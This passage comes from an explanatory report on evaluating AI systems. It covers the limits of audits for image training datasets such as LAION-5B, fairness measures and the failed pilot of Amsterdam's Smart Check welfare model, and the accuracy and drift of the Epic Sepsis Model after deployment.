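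California's act covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it probably doesn't apply to academics who compile a dataset, but it would apply to a large company that trains a model on that dataset. A person who wanted an image deleted might have to find and ask every such company.

### What each assessment tool can miss

| Tool | What it can reveal | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
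| Datasheet, a questionnaire that the makers complete | Purpose, sources, known risks, unsuitable uses | Problems the makers did not look for |
| Provenance record | The page or supplier an item came from | Whether the people shown agreed |
| Hash matching | Copies of images already on a list | New images and, with exact hashes, altered copies |
| Sample audit | Common problems and their approximate number | Rare items and anything outside the search |
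| Removal request | Items that somebody recognises and reports | Images of people who don't know they are included |

A datasheet works best as a list of things to investigate, as LAION's shows. In it, LAION acknowledged that the dataset contained sensitive content and advised that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models into production using the data as they were. Yet LAION chose a licence that allows commercial use, and companies did so anyway. In the section for an analysis of the effects on the people in the data, LAION cited criticism by other researchers and described no analysis of its own. The University of Washington had told LAION that the work needed no ethics review because the data were public and the team did not interact with the people shown.

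Poor records of where data came from can make even a correct finding useless. In 2025 Amazon scanned its AI training data and sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected abuse images, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). The company removed the images before training but could not say where they came from, so NCMEC could not trace them or get them taken down. Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack this information, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

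The Amazon reports also show how hash matching can mislead. The company accepted loose matches so as not to miss anything, and by its own account this produced many false positives. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025. As Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. The reporting form had a single box for anything connected with generative AI, and journalists and legislators took the reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images.

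Sample audits are good at finding résumés but poor at finding very rare images. If LAION-5B contained only the 1,008 confirmed abuse images, a random 0.1% sample would include about one on average, and the chance of including none would be:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁸ ≈ 36%

This is why Thiel started with the images most likely to be abusive instead of drawing a random sample.

Removal requests make the people least likely to know about the problem responsible for reporting it. Hong and colleagues report that when somebody found their own medical photographs in LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting them was responsible. Deleting an image from its website stops future users from fetching it there, but another site may have a copy. For example, Hong and colleagues traced one social security number in CommonPool to what appeared to be its owner's social media account, although the dataset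 linked to a different site. Organisations can search more effectively on people's behalf, as Human Rights Watch did for children.

### Who should answer for an open dataset?

The main argument for holding dataset makers responsible is that they can fix a problem once, before thousands of developers copy the data. Hong and colleagues call this treating the root and not the leaves. Checking images against existing hash lists before release takes far less work than tracing copies afterwards. LAION's warnings against commercial use don't remove this responsibility, because LAION could have foreseen that companies would ignore them.

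LAION replies that open datasets let anyone inspect the data and repeat the research. Thiel agrees that the Stanford study was possible only because LAION had published its dataset, and suspects that other generators have similar problems. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they scan their training data for abuse images, but outsiders can't check how well they do it. Penalizing only open projects would give developers a strong reason to keep their data secret. Thiel has already noticed less openness about how newer versions of Stable Diffusion were trained.

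Openness made the problems easier to find, but it doesn't justify publishing a dataset before basic checks. It seems reasonable to hold makers responsible for problems they could have found with the tools available at release, and developers for the data they choose to train on. Makers can also limit who downloads the data, as Re-LAION-5B does by requiring users to give their affiliation and agree to research use. Such limits would still allow most audits, though they might exclude independent researchers like Alex Champandard, whose tip about a caption helped start the Stanford study.

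A finding from October 2025 also supports having users check datasets. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity, had been available for download since 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that it contained nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful to minors. That is about one in a thousand, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B. Of 50 academic projects the centre reviewed, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used a model trained on it. Some researchers may therefore have screened out explicit images with software trained on images of abuse. The centre wants university ethics boards to ask where such data come from.

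New rules focus on disclosure. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, providers list the most heavily scraped web domains and describe in general terms their measures against illegal content. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary that includes whether their datasets contain personal information. Neither rule requires an independent audit. A list of domains for CommonPool might well include Pinterest's image server, which stored 53 of the 168 résumés, but it would not show that the dataset contained résumés.

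The datasets are growing. LAION's *News & releases* announces an open video collection of 13 million hours. One person working full time would need about 6,250 years to watch it, so assessors will again have to rely on software and samples.

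## Amsterdam's welfare model: from design to a failed pilot

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate. Dutch authorities already had a poor record with such software. That year it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the algorithm flagged non-Dutch nationals more often and that some families lost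 their homes. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. In 2020, a court in The Hague had ruled that SyRI, another national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful. Rotterdam had used a model since 2017 to help choose which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model's 315 inputs included age, gender and language skills, and that it was biased against women, parents and non-native speakers of Dutch. The city suspended the model.

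Amsterdam was both provider and deployer of Smart Check. Its own staff supplied the training records, built the model and handled the applications, so nobody had to guess how another organisation would use it. The city gave journalists the code and, because data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, ran their tests itself and returned the totals. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of public-sector systems in actual use, so this case is unusually well documented. The figures still need some caution because, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city could not fully reproduce its own results when it re-ran parts of its analysis.

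### A model for the first screening

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can refer it to the enforcement department if it looks suspicious. Investigators there can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. They may catch an error that would have left the applicant in debt, because people must repay any benefit they were not entitled to. But they find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, and the applicant may have to wait longer for the money.

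The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. Dutch law makes these aims hard to separate. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, points out that any breach of the duty to provide information counts as welfare fraud. An applicant who forgets to mention a savings account can therefore be put in the same category as one who hides it.

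Smart Check used 15 features, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds the contributions together, so staff can see how much each feature raised or lowered a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement.

The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a *proxy*, a feature that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a manual on finding and reducing bias in the city's models, gives the example of a school that removes nationality from its admissions model but still admits hardly any foreign applicants, because postcode and nationality are closely related. Removing obvious proxies helps but may leave others, such as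 the number of addresses a person has on file. People who rent rooms for short periods have more addresses on file than people with permanent leases, and recent migrants may well be overrepresented among these short-term renters.

### The Participation Council's objection

City staff completed a data protection impact assessment, a human rights impact assessment and several other reviews. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, first heard about Smart Check in late 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, it advised the city to stop the project.

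Openresearch.amsterdam, which hosts the city's own account of the project, lists three objections from the council. The council thought that variables such as year of birth made the model discriminatory. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate for finding a small number of irregular applications. In its letter, the council put fraudulent applications at about 3%. Finally, it objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

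The city removed age and several other variables in response to the complaint about bias, but this could not resolve the complaint about proportionality. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 97 of every 100 people whose data the model processes have committed no fraud, whichever variables it uses. Under HUDERIA, an objection like this could have led the team to reconsider whether it needed AI at all.

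Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the Participation Council would never have supported the plan because there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may be right, but that doesn't make the argument about proportionality wrong. The elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, after years of development, in the month when officials had planned to start the pilot. The city council later abolished the Participation Council on a proposal of 12 December 2023, according to the official notice by Gemeente Amsterdam (2024).

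### What the training records contained

Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which city staff had labelled as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If staff had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the model would learn to rate migrants' applications as riskier. A test against the same labels would then count some of its wrong flags as correct.

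The records also covered only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. Like the lender that never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, the city knew little about errors in the applications it had let through. The investigated cases were also far from typical, since more than half were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city could still build a model, but this difference caused trouble in the pilot.

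### Four measures of fairness

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. It was also 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

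Whether such a model is fair depends on what an assessor counts. The following table converts the rates that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version into numbers of people, for 10,000 applicants in each group:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 2,435 | 2,614 |
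| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 2,261 | 3,928 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group whose applications are worth investigating. Here it is 59.7% for non-Dutch applicants (3,536 + 2,435 of 10,000) and 47.0% for Dutch applicants (2,088 + 2,614). Four common measures of fairness give these results:

| Measure | Question | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 5,304 ÷ 10,000 = 53.0% | 3,458 ÷ 10,000 = 34.6% |
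| False discovery rate | What share of the flags is wrong? | 1,768 ÷ 5,304 = 33.3% | 1,370 ÷ 3,458 = 39.6% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does the model flag wrongly? | 1,768 ÷ 10,000 = 17.7% | 1,370 ÷ 10,000 = 13.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the people not worth investigating, what share does the model flag? | 1,768 ÷ 4,029 = 43.9% | 1,370 ÷ 5,298 = 25.9% |

A measure is satisfied if both groups have the same figure. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the false discovery rate. The model flagged them much more often, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Either group could therefore cite at least one measure as evidence of unfair treatment.

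The city chose the false positive share because its officials wanted the burden of needless investigations on applicants to fall evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly measured the model's efficiency.

This is a sensible aim, but the measure only partly captures it because it divides the wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications do need investigating. If the false positive share had been 15% in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with correct papers would still have had a 37% chance of a wrong flag (1,500 of 4,029), compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant with correct papers (1,500 of 5,298). The false positive rate would have shown this difference. However, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One difficulty is that the rate depends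 on how many borderline cases a group contains, as well as on how the model handles them.

None of the four is enough to show whether a system is lawful. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that a court would also ask whether the disadvantage has an objective justification, meaning a legitimate aim and a suitable, proportionate method with no less intrusive alternative. A gap between two percentages is a reason to look for such a justification but doesn't show whether one exists.

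### Why the measures conflict

The city could not have satisfied all the measures by trying harder. In 2017 Chouldechova published an identity that links them for any model that sorts people into two classes, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. With *p* for the base rate, and "catch rate" for the share of applications worth investigating that the model flags, it can take this form:

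false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate) × catch rate

The figures for the first version of Smart Check fit:

non-Dutch: 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 ≈ 44%

Dutch: 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 ≈ 26%

If a redesigned model had the same false discovery rate and the same catch rate for both groups, only the first factor would differ. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be about 1.7 times (1.48 ÷ 0.89) the rate for Dutch applicants. A group with more real cases receives more correct flags, so it must also receive more wrong flags for the proportion of wrong flags to stay the same. Those wrong flags fall on a smaller number of people with correct papers.

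The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises similar proofs for other combinations of measures, including statistical parity. The proofs show that the gaps can't all be zero, but a more accurate model can narrow several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it describes it as mathematically guaranteed that reducing bias on one measure will increase it on another.

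The identity also takes the base rates as given. If staff had judged non-Dutch people more harshly in the past, part of the difference between 59.7% and 47.0% came from that bias, and nobody could tell from these records how much.

### Reweighting

The analysts tried to correct the model by *reweighting* the training data, making some past cases count more than others during training. Among non-Western people's cases, they gave less weight to those that were worth investigating and more to those that were not. They did the opposite for Western people's cases.

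Consider invented records of 100 non-Western people, 60 of them worth investigating, and 100 Western people, 40 of them worth investigating. One standard method calculates the weight of each case as follows:

weight = number expected if nationality made no difference ÷ actual number

Half of the 200 cases are worth investigating, so the expected number is 50 in each group. Each of the 60 non-Western cases worth investigating gets a weight of 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83, and each of the 40 Western ones gets 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25. Among the cases not worth investigating, each of the 40 non-Western ones gets 1.25 and each of the 60 Western ones gets 0.83. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 50%, so a feature that only indicates nationality no longer helps the model predict the label.

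After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, which was the measure the city had chosen. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

The city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which is unusual. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the bias in the model's first version. The reweighted model looked fairer overall than the caseworkers.

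Other gaps remained or grew. The analysts did not try to correct the bias against men. The difference in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this gap widened too. The city did not know this because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

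Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Combining characteristics in this way quickly makes the groups too small to test. Five characteristics with two values each produce 32 combinations, and 3,400 records divided evenly among them would leave about 106 people in each. If the groups were uneven, some would have far fewer.

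### The pilot

In spring 2023 the city added Smart Check to the government's public Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better at choosing applications to investigate. These claims were based on tests done before the pilot. The entry still contains them, although the city edited it in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use.

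The model then checked nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says the model checked all incoming applications from June to August.

The two main accounts of the investigation also differ on what caseworkers did. The feature published by the Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed the same applications as the model at the same time. According to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, the model "fully replaced" the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register entry suggests a possible explanation. An enforcement employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation began, and the staff who handled unflagged applications could still refer them to enforcement. Staff may therefore have seen every application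 without first judging it independently of the model, as a comparison requires. If so, nobody knows which of those 1,600 applicants caseworkers would have flagged.

Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose, though the model was supposed to reduce it, and that the chance of finding a faulty application barely changed. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be flagged this way than non-Dutch applicants.

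The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is better supported because it is based on counts of right and wrong flags that the city supplied, whereas the city's summary gives no figures.

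It may be fair to call the pilot's evidence on bias "inconclusive". If the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 146 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in both groups, that figure would fall to about 0.5%, so the conclusion depends heavily on the real numbers of women and men. An inconclusive result was still not enough, because the designers had promised to show that the model was fair.

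### Why it flagged too many people

The training records offer a good explanation for the extra investigations. Imagine a model that catches 70% of the applications worth investigating and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. The next table applies it to 1,000 people, first with a base rate like that of the training data and then with the rate at which caseworkers flagged people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 7% |
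|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 500 | 70 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 49 |
| Not worth investigating | 500 | 930 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 279 |
| All flags | 500 | 328 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 30% | 85% |

Both columns describe the same model. In a test on past investigations, it would look useful. Among ordinary applicants, it would flag 328 people, while caseworkers would flag about 70, and most of the 328 would have done nothing wrong. The true base rate might be even lower than 7%, because caseworkers' flags are often wrong too. At the 3% the Participation Council mentioned, 93% of the model's flags would be wrong. The real model did better than this, since the chance of finding a faulty application hardly changed, but the same mismatch would push it in that direction.

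This problem was present from the first day of the pilot, unlike drift, which develops while a system is in use. The city could have corrected it fairly easily by raising the threshold above 0.56 so that the model flagged fewer people. In the invented case, a stricter threshold might catch 40% of the applications worth investigating and wrongly flag 3% of the rest. That would give 28 correct flags and 28 wrong ones, but it would miss 42 of the 70 faulty applications.

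The mismatch does not explain why the bias reversed. A low threshold produces too many wrong flags overall, but there is no obvious reason it would shift them from men to women and from foreigners to Dutch nationals. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality if the 2023 applicants differed from those in the old records, but it would not directly explain the shift from men to women, because the analysts had not reweighted by gender. Chance may also have contributed. The published analyses do not explain the reversal, so the city had no specific fault to repair.

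### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that the project would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was necessary or useful enough to justify the risk. The team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. But the team could not rule out that the model discriminated, and in late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

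One reading of this history is that the assessment worked. The city decided in advance what to measure, tried the model on a limited number of people, found that it failed and withdrew it within months. In the childcare scandal, wrongful accusations continued for six years. An organisation that had not checked for bias would probably have kept Smart Check, as Rotterdam kept its model until journalists examined it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

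Much of this is true, but the model had passed the checks before the pilot, and the city learned that those checks were wrong only after real applicants had faced investigations because of the model. The city could have repeated its harmless 2022 test on new applications and compared the number of flags with the number caseworkers usually raised. That might well have revealed the excess flags before they led to any investigations.

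The Participation Council and de Zwart concluded instead that no assessment could have made the system legitimate, because the city should not have been scoring welfare applicants at all. De Zwart said the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". Amnesty International (2023) considers it practically impossible to develop such systems without bias or discrimination. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, Weerts partly agrees but thinks a system could be acceptable in some cases if its makers "really do it right". She also doubts that this would be worth the cost of the experts and maintenance, and suggests preventing fraud might be a better use of money.

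A model shouldn't be ruled out just because some bias will remain, since caseworkers are biased too. The argument that the model was unnecessary is stronger. The Participation Council made it in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, and the city could have examined it without training a model. It would have had to compare Smart Check with alternatives such as clearer forms, a phone call to applicants about missing documents, or more staff. De Zwart proposed using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. A wrong flag might then lead to an unnecessary letter, which is much less harmful than an unannounced home visit.

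Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects to the decision for another reason. When the city stopped the pilot, it returned to a process that its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so, but she did not see that as a reason to add an algorithm.

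Berkers and Chen are right that stopping the model was not neutral. But the pilot gave the city no good evidence that Smart Check would make applicants better off, and an official who makes a mistake can often explain it and correct the next decision. The city's follow-up was weak. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

In its 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam concedes that it can't prevent bias, because everyone has it. A second employee checks each decision on an application, and staff can take training on dealing with differences. The city recorded 301 complaints about how welfare staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, and only four since 2020 whose subject line mentioned discrimination. Amsterdam does not sort these complaints by type, and, as with New York City's hiring law, a low number of complaints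 is weak evidence of fair treatment.

The letter also announced a more informative step, a pilot in which staff would investigate some randomly chosen people as well as those who looked suspicious. If they checked 1,000 people at random and found 70 faulty cases, the city could estimate the base rate at 7%, with a margin of about 1.6 percentage points either way. It could also compare groups without relying on anyone's suspicions. Staff would be investigating 930 people who had done nothing wrong, so the city would need to make the checks as light as possible. But random checks would have supplied the figures that Smart Check's designers lacked in 2019, and the city could have run them before it built a model.

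## A hospital sepsis alert: monitoring accuracy after deployment

Amsterdam withdrew its model after a few months in use, but hundreds of US hospitals have relied for years on the Epic Sepsis Model. Many switched it on before independent researchers had tested it properly. Epic Systems released the model in 2018 to warn staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's record-keeping software. Prompt antibiotics can save the patient, but early signs such as fever and a fast pulse have many other causes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

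### How the alert works

Every 15 minutes, the software reads each patient's record and calculates a score from 0 to 100. The current version uses 66 features, including vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and medication (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to consider treatment.

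Researchers mostly judge the model by three measures. *Sensitivity*, or the catch rate, is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags beforehand. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis. The *AUROC* is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

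### The Michigan test

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the published figures give these totals:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
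|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. As with Amsterdam's welfare model, most flags were wrong partly because the condition is uncommon.

Even the 843 correct alerts overstate the benefit, because doctors had often noticed the sepsis themselves. Only 183 of these alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom doctors were overlooking. At ten minutes per check, that is a little over six hours of work, which many hospitals would consider worthwhile. This calculation assumes that staff take every alert equally seriously, but people who see mostly false alerts tend to start ignoring them, a problem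 known as alert fatigue.

Much of the gap between the two AUROCs came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version also used antibiotics as an input. With a model built this way, a high score can count as a correct prediction even if a doctor has already acted. The Michigan team discarded such late scores. Singh said that Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

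Tests elsewhere gave mixed results. Tuttle and colleagues cite AUROCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses most need a good warning, but a 2023 study found that the model did worse there, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

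### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, trained on a standard clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. Hospitals can tune this version to their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than version 1 at every site. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could easily get far too many alerts or far too few.

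The test also left out some of the earliest cases. In a patient's first hour, the model can't give a reliable score without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the definition in that hour, before the result was available. If the model caught 60% of the others, it gave useful warning for about 42% of all sepsis patients (0.60 × 0.70). Doctors may well recognise many of the early cases unaided, but a hospital shouldn't expect the model to catch them.

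Measured accuracy also depends on which patients are included and how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, without showing staff the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 across all 198,494 visits, but 68% of these visits were by people who went home from the emergency department and very rarely had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Under two other official definitions of sepsis, the overall AUROC was 0.85 and 0.94.

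Tuttle and colleagues analysed one set of records from Tufts Medicine, another Boston group, in two ways. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours. The second method, which is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift, found 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alert could mute a later correct one. Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients, so other hospitals may get better results.

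Epic told the journalist Anuja Vaidya in 2026 that most critical studies concern its first-generation models, and that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model to local conditions. This is a fair defence of version 2, but not of the earlier version, which more than 100 organisations were still using in 2025. None of these tests of version 2 measured whether it saves lives.

### Three kinds of drift

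A sepsis alert that is accurate when deployed won't stay accurate indefinitely, because patients and treatments change. This drift can be a change in the alert's inputs, in how common sepsis is, or in how the inputs relate to sepsis.

In the first months of COVID-19, the model's inputs changed because hospitals cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from version 1 three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each hospital group. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

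For a change in how common the outcome is, the best example comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, a public network of hospitals and clinics. Its risk score predicts which patients will enter hospital or die within 90 days, and several of its offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that the share of patients with either outcome fell from 3.76% in 2017 to 2.97% in 2021. The positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. In 2017 the top tenth had contained 48.4% of the patients who went on to enter hospital or die. If that share had stayed exactly the same, the positive predictive value would have been:

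2017: 48.4% × 3.76% ÷ 10% ≈ 18.2%

2021: 48.4% × 2.97% ÷ 10% ≈ 14.4%

The lower frequency therefore explains almost all of the fall. Some inputs had also changed, including the use of telehealth, but removing them from the model didn't reduce the drift.

The relation between a model's inputs and the outcome can change over time, as it did in heart surgery in Britain and Ireland. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after an operation. Between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, partly because patients were older, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Surgery and aftercare had probably improved, so the same risk factors led to fewer deaths. The AUROC showed no steady decline because the model still ranked patients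 by risk in roughly the right order. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would therefore have missed that the predicted risk had become nearly three times the actual death rate.

### Why a working alert spoils its own evaluation

An alert also changes the records that researchers use to judge it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model flags 280 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 40 of the 80.

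| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After early treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 80 | 40 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 80 ÷ 280 = 29% | 40 ÷ 280 = 14% |

Treatment prompted by the alert has prevented sepsis in 40 people, yet the model looks worse on both measures. If treatment had prevented all 80 cases, the model's apparent sensitivity would be zero. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulations and warns that hospitals could stop using a model that works.

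A sepsis alert can also appear more accurate than it is. A patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition only if a clinician has ordered a culture (a test for microbes) and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. The record would then show sepsis, and the alert would look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 replaced version 1, which makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because prevented cases could have offset extra diagnoses.

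The most reliable solution is to withhold the alert from randomly chosen patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, did this with version 1 in its emergency department. Tarabichi and colleagues reported in 2022 that patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 3.0 hours when they could not. Even a model that performed poorly elsewhere can therefore be useful in the right setting. But once staff rely on an alert, withholding it may put patients at risk.

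Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the alert prevented and adding them back. In the example above, the corrected positive predictive value would be:

(40 observed + 40 prevented) ÷ 280 ≈ 29%

The method works only with a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully check that estimate without knowing what would have happened without treatment. It also assumes one prediction per patient, while Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes.

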